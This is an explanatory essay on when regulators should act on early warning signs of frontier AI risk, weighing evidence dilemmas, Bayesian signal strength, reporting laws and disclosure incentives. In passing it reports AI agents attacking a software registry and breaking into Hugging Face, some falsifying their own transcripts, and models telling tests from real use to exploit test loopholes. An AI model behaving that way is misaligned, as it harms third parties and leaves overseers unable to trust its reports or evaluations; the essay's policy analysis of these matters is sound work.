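# When regulators should act on early warnings of AI risk during a boom

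## Why the timing of AI rules is hard

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Testers sometimes find abilities that people could misuse to do serious damage, or signs that a model will do things its makers never intended. Governments that want to respond have to decide when. Strict rules at the first bad test result may hold back a useful technology over a danger that never arrives, but waiting for certainty may mean waiting until a disaster happens.

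Suppose that in the weeks before a company is due to release a new model, its testers find that the model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The network was a mock-up, so nobody has come to harm. The company tells the government, adds some safeguards and plans to release the model on schedule. The company's market value has doubled within a year, and pension funds own a good part of it. An official has a week to advise a minister on what to do.

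In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, documents these releases. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit their strongest models for government testing before release. The same day Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed that it had filed to sell shares to the public, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026).

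The test result in the official's file is a warning sign, meaning an observation made before serious harm that raises the probability that a risk is real. The official could recommend more money for research on the risk, publish guidance, or ask the company for a voluntary pledge. These might help, but they don't oblige the company to change its plans. Tightening means any binding step that makes developing or releasing AI slower, more expensive, or conditional on approval. It is the only one of these options that can hold up a release the company wants to make, and the only one that can do much damage if the danger turns out not to be real.

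### The Collingridge dilemma

The timing problem is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued that a young technology is easy to change, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the economy has grown around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a policy blog, quotes Collingridge as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

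Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design of cars or the rules for using them, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the time scientists in Los Angeles worked out in the 1950s that car exhaust was causing the city's smog, cars were already in wide use.

This is not a strict law, since people do sometimes control technologies well. The environmental lawyer Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, separates two things a regulator needs: enough knowledge to choose a response, and enough legal, political and technical control to carry it out. The two conflict, but how severely varies a lot from case to case. Some new machines do harm in familiar ways, such as through fumes from burning fuel, so regulators know early what to look for. With nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge of the rare, terrible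 failure is poor, but control is strong because a fairly small number of competent operators run the systems, engineers build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules as such.

Parson also cites early research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. Scientists paused some of that work in the 1970s while experts assessed the danger, then resumed it under tighter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. Parson admits that this is weaker evidence than it seems, since the researchers may have been lucky. The hard cases tend to involve a mechanism of harm that nobody had suspected. Chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, already in large-scale use, were destroying the ozone layer, and the science then became hard to separate from the industry's interests.

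Parson, writing before today's chatbots, considered artificial intelligence one of the hardest technologies to regulate. He described it as a loose set of techniques whose dangers depend on how people use them, so any rule is likely to target the wrong thing. For frontier models, that now looks too pessimistic about control. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can therefore do it, and regulators can identify them. In this respect, frontier AI is closer to aviation than to the home gene-editing kits that worried Parson.

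The comparison does not hold for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. The car took decades to become hard to change, but most control over an open-weight model ends the day it is released, because no one can recall it. This seems a better reason for deciding early than anything in Collingridge's original examples. Speed matters for closed models too. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that earlier technologies usually took decades to get from breakthrough to widespread use, while advances in AI come within months. An AI technology may go from hard to predict to hard to control in less time than it takes to draft a law.

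Much of Collingridge's argument concerns ways out of his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of it. Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options open, to avoid depending on a few very large and specialised installations, and above all to prefer decisions that they can correct later. The official with a week to spare may be unable to forecast the model's effects, but can still ask which choice would be easier to undo.

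### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about the risks comes in slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage.

The evidence dilemma overlaps with Collingridge's dilemma, but acting late is a problem for a different reason. Collingridge's late regulator knows what is wrong, but fixing it has become too difficult or expensive. In the evidence dilemma, the first evidence may be the harm itself, so waiting for it can allow serious damage even when a technology has no settled users, as with a model that only its developer has run.

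Collingridge worried that an early regulator would know too little to justify any control. Bengio and colleagues also worry that a bad early rule will last. Compliance departments, auditors and agencies grow up around a rule, as garages and suburbs did around the car, and some of them will want to keep it whether or not it works.

The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find solid evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's role in cybersecurity weaknesses. For dangers from future AI abilities, the evidence is mainly modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. Officials worried about hacking can look at what criminals are already doing, but they have much less to go on when the worry is a model escaping human control.

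Evidence also goes out of date. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, drew on work published before December 2025. It concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The break-in does not meet that definition, because OpenAI could report it and help repair the damage. Still, an official who in February had planned on several quiet years would have had to reconsider by the summer.

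### Two errors and who pays for them

A false alarm is a warning sign of a risk that turns out not to be real, or a rule based on such a sign. A missed warning is a sign of a real risk that nobody acted on in time. Regulators can't tell the two apart when they have to decide. If they react to weaker signs, they will miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms. Better evidence would reduce both errors, but it takes time to gather.

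The losses from a delay fall on different people, and some are harder to see than others. If the official delays the model and the danger was never real, the company loses sales, its investors lose money, and a competitor may take its customers. The company and its investors know about these losses within days. A laboratory that would have used the model to find a drug sooner does not know what it has missed. Winter and Bullock add that heavy restrictions may push development towards countries with less oversight, in which case the public bears the losses from the rule without getting the safety.

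If the official allows the model's release and the danger was real, most of the harm falls on people who neither sold nor bought the model. For example, criminals might use it to steal records from a hospital that never bought anything from the developer. The company would suffer too, and Winter and Bullock acknowledge that developers have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin their reputation and lead regulators to act against them. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and the worst harms on the official's list could far exceed that.

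Parson describes the same imbalance for new technologies in general. Their benefits tend to be expected, concrete and immediate, and go to particular people, while their harms tend to be unexpected, delayed and shared by everyone. Political pressure therefore favours waiting, especially during a boom, when there is more to lose in the short term. Parson cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters (1993), who argued that political pressure leads governments to read uncertain estimates of fish stocks optimistically, so that boats overfish even where the law is meant to prevent it. AI test results that might indicate danger are open to the same optimistic reading.

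Regulators can also lean too far towards caution. When a technology frightens people, caution can become the easy choice and its harms can go unnoticed. Parson regards nuclear safety as a success but allows that it may include too much precaution, some of it expensive or useless. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and projections put later cancer deaths at around 4,000. Parson compares this with an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. People had reason to fear reactors, but a country that burns coal for longer because of that fear also loses lives, and no inquiry examines those deaths.

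### Who can tighten the rules

A promise counts as tightening only if someone can enforce it. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and independent audits, which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Under European law, by contrast, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a serious risk and the Commission can make them binding by decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*, so the same promise would then count as tightening.

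Reporting duties are a borderline case. They bind companies and impose some burden on them, so they count as mild tightening. But Winter and Bullock recommend them, along with government testing capacity and whistleblower protection, as ways to prepare for regulation without restricting anyone much.

As of December 2026, the authorities that matter most have very unequal powers:

- The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has enforced the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model itself, and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out.
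- In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Trump's June order adds a period of early government access, also voluntary, and states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, as Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports.
- Several US states, among them California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on frontier developers that centre on disclosure and reporting. A draft federal bill that circulated in June would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).
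- The United Kingdom has no statute aimed at frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them with the companies' consent and cannot block a release.
- China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. Its internet regulator can therefore hold back a launch, though its main concern has been what such services tell the public.

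On paper the AI Office has the strongest tools for a case like the official's, but its legal power is weakest while a model is still in the laboratory, which is when the alarming result would arrive. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, a gap that Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) examines. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The article notes that such a broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. Article 93 also requires an evaluation to have raised "serious and substantiated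 concern" before the Commission can call for measures against a large-scale risk.

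## What counts as a warning sign, and who sees it

Someone has to notice a warning sign and report it before a regulator can weigh it. With frontier AI, that person usually works for the company that built the model and has colleagues who want it released. The value of a sign therefore depends partly on its type and partly on how it reached the regulator.

### Four kinds of sign

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities and compare the results with thresholds they have declared in advance, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how they will manage the risks of more capable models. When developers added safeguards that year, the tests had neither shown nor ruled out that a model had crossed the biological weapons threshold.

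An incident occurs when a model does something harmful or alarming that its makers did not plan. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, flooded the public software registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, describes this case along with a June breach of an Australian government health portal and the July break-in at Hugging Face. Incidents like these, which do limited harm but show what a larger one could look like, are warning shots. In a near miss, no harm occurs, perhaps because someone notices an escaping agent in time.

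Trend measures track progress across many models. One is the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish, judged by how long the same work would take a person. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. This trend does no harm in itself and does not point to any particular danger. Leading systems also still failed at some seemingly simple tasks, so programming may be a poor guide to other abilities. But a steep trend is a reason to think that the next dangerous ability may arrive sooner than regulators have planned for.

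Insiders are people whose work gives them knowledge that outsiders lack. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to "slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind posted their support, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary. One of Amodei's reasons was that swarms of misaligned agents could do serious harm. Researchers' survey answers also count as insider warnings. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an economics paper, cites surveys in which roughly half of leading AI researchers put the risk of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more.

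Test results, trend measures and near misses come before harm, while all other incidents have already caused some. Insiders can speak up at any time. But the early signs are easier to dispute. A flooded software registry is a fact, whereas inferring a danger to the public from AI models' ability to complete longer programming tasks takes several assumptions, and a company that wants to release a model can question each of them.

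### What one sign is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, can put a number on a sign. Suppose an official thinks that a certain risk has a 5 percent chance of being real. A test for it gives an alarming result in 80 percent of cases where the risk is real and in 20 percent of cases where it is not. The test comes back alarming. The probability that the risk is real is now:

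(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 17 percent

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 suspected risks are real, and that 40 of those 50 produce an alarming result. Of the 950 that are not real, 190 also produce one. An official who receives an alarming result therefore has one of 230, and only 40 of those come from real risks. A company could truthfully tell the official that the risk is probably not real, and a campaigner could truthfully reply that it is more than three times as likely to be real as it was before the result.

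The strength of the sign is the ratio of 80 to 20, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. An alarming result is four times as common where the risk is real, so it multiplies the odds by four, from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17 percent. A finding that testers could not rule out a danger usually has a lower ratio, because it is also common where there is no danger. If it appeared in 95 percent of real cases and 60 percent of the others, it would raise the official's estimate from 5 percent to only about 8 percent.

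All of these figures are invented. There aren't enough past AI disasters to measure how often a given test gives a correct warning, and nobody can look up the starting probability either. Two officials who agree entirely about a test can still disagree about the danger if they start from different probabilities. After the same alarming result, an official who began at 1 percent should believe the risk has a 4 percent chance of being real, while one who began at 20 percent should believe it has a 50 percent chance.

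A second alarming result, if it is independent, multiplies the odds by four again and raises the official's estimate from 17 percent to about 46 percent. A third would raise it to 77 percent. Two tests are independent if, among real risks, those that set off one test are no more likely than the rest to set off the other, and the same is true among unreal risks.

Tests of the same ability rarely meet that condition. Suppose a company gives its model two sets of questions about virology. The model may do well on both because its training data included the textbooks, yet be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Both tests would then mislead for the same reason. If the second test always repeats the first one's result, the probability stays at 17 percent. If it repeats the first result half the time and gives an independent result the other half, the probability rises to 24 percent,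 still well below 46 percent.

Warning signs of different kinds are more likely to be independent, since a flaw in a question set doesn't affect whether an agent attacks a software registry. But they can still share a source. Amodei's warning about swarms of agents came after the break-in at Hugging Face, so an official who treats the two as separate evidence is probably counting some of it twice.

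### How signs mislead

Some models behave differently when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues find that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Suppose this cuts the share of real risks that the test catches from 80 percent to 30 percent, while the false alarm rate stays at 20 percent. An alarming result then raises the official's estimate from 5 percent to only about 7 percent. The effect on reassuring results is probably more serious, because companies rely on those when they release a model. A clean result would have lowered the estimate from 5 percent to 1.3 percent on the original test, but lowers it only to 4.4 percent on the weakened one. Records of a model's actions can also be unreliable. LawAI notes that some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in falsified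 their own transcripts.

Other harms are hard to count. Bengio and colleagues find plenty of documented cases of people using AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe these are. If complaints rise, a regulator can't easily tell whether there is more fraud or whether more victims have recognised it. Some of the evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses. A company can study the accounts on its own service, but it can't see how criminals use an open-weight model on their own machines.

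Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face break-in and reported it to the European AI Office, but it did not report the attack on the Ruby registry to the Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the law may explain part of this. Selective disclosure mainly makes silence less informative. If a company passes on only half of its alarming results, chosen at random, each report is as informative as before, because the likelihood ratio is still four. But hearing nothing lowers the official's 5 percent estimate only to 3.4 percent, compared with 1.3 percent under full disclosure. If the company is more inclined to withhold results that point to real dangers, silence is even less informative.

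### From the laboratory to the regulator

Three American states have passed laws requiring some disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, as the lawyer Tam notes. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois followed on 6 July, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Californian deadlines below come from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, and the other details come mainly from two statutes, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

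| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
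| Summaries of risk from internal use | Quarterly | Every three months, unless agreed otherwise | Every three months, unless agreed otherwise |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |

The deadlines differ, but all three states ask for reports of much the same thing, a "critical safety incident". It has four categories:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals the weights of a frontier model (its trained parameters), and death or bodily injury results.
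- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour do not count.

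The official described earlier has a file on a model that broke into a mock-up of a well-defended network. No one died, nothing of value was lost and the model deceived nobody, so the company would not have to report the result as an incident in any of the three states. The result might appear in the next quarterly summary if the company had assessed the risk from its own internal use of the model. Otherwise the official would learn of it when the public did, from the report on risk assessments that a large developer must publish when it releases a model, and by then the official's week for advising a minister would be over.

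LawAI makes a similar complaint about SB 53. Three of its four categories of reportable incident apply only once serious harm has occurred, and the fourth, for deception, depends on a judgement about "materially increased" risk that no developer can make with confidence. An agent could escape its test environment and attack another company without triggering a report. LawAI slightly overstates the problem by saying the three categories require physical harm, since damage above $1 billion also counts. The New York State Senate text defines property as "tangible or intangible", so the theft of very valuable data might qualify there. The 2026 events at the Ruby registry were still far below that threshold.

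The reports require little detail. Under SB 53 a developer need only state when the incident happened, why it counts as one and whether the company was using the model internally, and add a "short and plain" description. LawAI points out that the law does not let the state demand a technical investigation or a follow-up, or pass the report to other developers who may have the same weakness. The public gets one anonymised summary a year. LawAI's main proposal is to make certain events reportable whether or not harm follows, including any autonomous cyberattack by a model and any case of a model circumventing its developer's controls. It also wants developers to report near misses, and the duty to cover all of a frontier developer's models. The laws now cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

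The case for the current approach is that it was meant as a starting point. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives the state some means of checking, so that later laws can rest on better information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. It comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. This is a good argument against telling companies how to build a model, but a weaker one for keeping the list of reportable events narrow, since the state can require companies to report a break-in without predicting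 how models will develop. Ziosi and colleagues also say that California will need to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The audit covers compliance with the law and with the company's own framework, so a company that set itself a lax threshold and kept to it could pass.

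New York's penalties are also modest. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2 percent of any large developer's annual revenue. The European Commission's fines can be many times larger.

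The European duty has problems of its own. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. But legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a particular purpose, and added the rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

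- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to LawAI, "property" here seems to mean physical objects. If so, a model could break into a company's servers and the model's developer would not have to report it to the AI Office.

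The Commission has tried to fix this through guidance. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires a report if a model's involvement led to such a breach. Neither document binds the courts, but LawAI regards them together as the most authoritative reading available until a court rules. It is also unclear whether near misses count.

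The larger gap is the Act's limited coverage of unreleased models. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, warns that incidents during testing may fall outside the rules altogether. LawAI thinks the Act may reach further, but treats the question as open. In the Hugging Face case, the model that did most of the damage was internal. The reporting duty plausibly applied because agents running on a second model also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to tell the AI Office anything. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must report evaluation results for the models it covers, so a result like the one in the official's file could reach Brussels that way, though not necessarily within the week.

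In the United Kingdom, the government learns of warning signs from a company's laboratory only if the company cooperates. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Mondaq describes as a first for a major model. Anthropic broke no rule, and its decision is very weak evidence about the model itself. But it shows that the institute can lose sight of a leading model whenever a developer declines to take part.

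### What companies gain by keeping quiet

Because so much disclosure is voluntary, a regulator needs to know when a company has reason to be honest. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models this problem as a game in which a regulator must decide whether to approve a new technology without knowing how good it is. Several firms do know, and each can recommend approval, recommend keeping things as they are, or say nothing. One firm, the incumbent, already dominates the existing market, while the others, the entrants, earn nothing unless the regulator approves. After approval, the firm with the best version takes the whole market and earns a profit equal to its product's quality. If even the best version falls below a certain quality, society suffers a harm that the firms do not bear.

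A made-up example shows how a regulator can get the same advice about an excellent technology and a harmful one. Suppose the incumbent's existing product is worth 10, and anything below 5 is harmful. If the new technology is excellent, the incumbent's version would be worth 12 and an entrant's 15. The entrant recommends approval. The incumbent would lose the market, so it recommends keeping the old technology and does not mention that the new one is better. If the new technology is harmful, the incumbent's version would be worth 2 and the entrant's 3. The entrant still recommends approval, because a product worth 3 is better for it than no product, and the incumbent still recommends against it.

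Callander and Li find that a firm without competitors would tell the regulator the truth, because its profit rises and falls with the public benefit. More competitors make the advice less informative. If the regulator approves new technology by default, she hears of a harmful one only when the incumbent would have won the new market, since otherwise some entrant speaks in favour of it. All the firms in the model are equally likely to produce the best version, so the regulator learns of half of the harmful technologies when there are two firms, and only a fifth when there are five. The version of the model with default approval and several firms seems closest to AI, because most governments currently let companies release models unless there is a specific reason not to, and several companies are competing at the frontier.

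The model simplifies by measuring a technology on one scale, so a harmful product always earns less than the product it replaces. But a frontier AI model can be both very profitable and dangerous, for instance because it is excellent at finding flaws in software. A company with such a model has more reason to keep quiet than the incumbent in the game. Callander and Li also acknowledge other equilibria in which all the firms tell the truth, but they consider these unrealistic because firms with nothing to gain would still have to lobby.

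The model does help interpret the insiders' statements of 2026, because in it an incumbent's objection to a new technology may reflect either real harm or only the fear of losing the market. Mondaq reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that this could be "moat digging", a way to keep out smaller rivals. The call for a slowdown came from the heads of leading companies, so their position alone doesn't show whether they were responding to real harm or protecting their market. A company's conduct is better evidence. *Robust Technology Regulation* describes a form of regulation under which a firm becomes pessimistic enough to stop development only when the regulator would also want it to stop.

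Callander and Li's result covers only claims that firms cannot back with hard evidence. Audits, compulsory test reports and government testing all supply evidence that a regulator can check, which is a strong reason to want them. Another approach is to change what a company gains by speaking. LawAI suggests borrowing from aviation, where people who report an incident receive protection from sanctions. In a milder version, the AI Office would promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. The drawback is that some companies would escape punishment for serious carelessness, but a regulator who hears about it can at least do something about it.

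### What employees can pass on

Employees can pass on information that their company does not, but they take a risk when they do. Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher who has discussed an unreleased model with an outside evaluator. The company says the researcher broke its confidentiality rules, while the researcher says that talking to evaluators was part of the job.

Both accounts could be true. A company has good reasons to control who sends out details of unreleased models, some of which would help an attacker, and an employee can break the company's rules while trying to raise a real concern. The dismissal would matter to a regulator because other employees might become less willing to speak, even if the company had acted within its rights, but it would not be a warning sign about any particular model.

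State laws offer some help to employees who report risks. The Illinois General Assembly text provides for reports from staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and exempts those reports from freedom-of-information requests. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to Tam. But laws that protect employees who go to the authorities may do little for those who speak to a private evaluator instead.

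## How much evidence justifies tightening

An official who hears of a warning sign in time still has to decide whether it is strong enough to act on. In the earlier example, one alarming test raised the official's estimate of the danger from 5 percent to 17 percent. Whether 17 percent is enough to justify tightening depends on the drawbacks of tightening and how much harm it would prevent.

### A threshold for acting

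Let p be the probability that the risk is real, and H the harm it would do if nobody acted. Let C be the cost of tightening, and r the share of the harm that tightening would avert. C and H need the same unit, such as billions of dollars. If the official does nothing, the expected loss is pH. If the official tightens, society pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − r)H, because the new rule prevents only part of the harm. Tightening is the better choice when

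C + p(1 − r)H < pH

which simplifies to

p > C/(rH)

Suppose that tightening costs 10, that the harm would be 400, and that tightening would avert half of it. Tightening is then justified if the probability of harm exceeds 10 ÷ (0.5 × 400), or 5 percent. At the official's 17 percent, the expected benefit is 0.17 × 200, or 34, more than three times the cost.

Regulators who follow this threshold will usually turn out to have acted unnecessarily. If they tightened in 100 cases like this one, they would impose costs of 1,000. The danger would be real in about 17 cases, and tightening in those would avert harm worth 3,400. In the other 83, tightening would achieve nothing, and companies that lost sales could correctly say it was unnecessary. Regulators who waited until they were 50 percent sure would avoid all 83 false alarms but leave the public worse off by 2,400.

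The bar depends heavily on the inputs. If tightening averted only a tenth of the harm, the bar would be 25 percent, and if it cost 40, the bar would be 20 percent. In either case, a probability of 17 percent would be too low to justify acting. But if the harm were 4,000, half a percent would be enough. Officials who agree about p can therefore disagree about what to do, and their disagreement may be about how well the proposed rule would work.

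The threshold also simplifies the choice. It treats the decision as final, although an official can often wait for another test, or delay a release for three months and then reconsider. It gives no extra weight to losses a society could not recover from, and the risk of such losses would be a reason to set it lower. Using it also requires someone to estimate p, and much of the dispute about AI starts with that estimate.

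### The case for a high bar

In September 2024, 17 researchers urged caution about new rules in a widely discussed paper, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard". They were responding partly to the fight over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed the same month. They worried that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. For example, they pointed out that no solid evidence supported the computing-power thresholds at which American and European rules began to apply to a model.

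Bommasani and colleagues did not say how high the standard should be. Some of their argument follows from the threshold, because a highly committal policy has a high C and so needs a higher p. Their other main idea, marginal risk, affects H. Marginal risk is the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing technology, such as a search engine. If criminals could already do 300 of the 400 in damage with existing tools, the new model adds only 100, and the threshold rises from 5 percent to 20 percent. Counting only the added harm seems right, and advocates of strict rules sometimes forget to do it. But a high standard that stayed the same however large the possible harm would be hard to defend.

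Martin Casado, a partner at the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, takes a harder line in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He argues that governments should not depart from existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risks, and that discussion of those risks was still mostly hypothetical. He gives two examples of misplaced fear. Many people called OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models have since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. Others expected deepfakes to distort the 2024 US presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful case. Casado told Fortune (2024), "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?"

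Two false alarms are weak evidence that the bar is too low. If each alarm has a 17 percent chance of being real, two in a row will be false about 69 percent of the time, even when acting on both was sensible. Counting the alarms that proved right as well would give better evidence. Casado's description of the evidence is also out of date, because OpenAI's models broke into a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

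The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on the probability p. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. One way is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to human extinction from AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. If the bar for some drastic measure were 1 percent, whether regulators took it would depend on which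 group they relied on.

A forecaster's track record doesn't help much in judging their estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never reports a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring method, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting or AI safety research. Since the harm is extinction, H is so large that even a tiny probability p would justify halting AI development. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

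Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on the view that a legitimate government should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. An official who does nothing because p is unknown makes the same choice as one who is sure that p is below the bar. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* accepts that no AI catastrophe has occurred from which to calculate statistics, but denies that this is a good reason to avoid regulation. The essay is mainly about extinction, and its argument is weaker for more ordinary dangers. Computer break-ins are common, and further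 tests can show whether a model is good at them, so an official has some evidence for estimating the risk from the model in the file.

Their more recent work concentrates on the downsides of drastic measures. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, lists features that make an intervention extraordinary: restricting an activity because of harm that is expected but not yet seen, burdening companies not directly responsible for the harm (such as the developer of a model that a criminal misuses), and bypassing the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. By this standard, blocking the release of the model in the official's file would need strong evidence, because it has at least the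 first two features.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. If hospitals and power companies secured their computers, H would be smaller whichever model attackers used, and there would be less reason to restrict any model. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American government has done little of this work, so the official has to use the value of H for hospitals as they are now, many of them still poorly defended.

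### Where the evidence comes from

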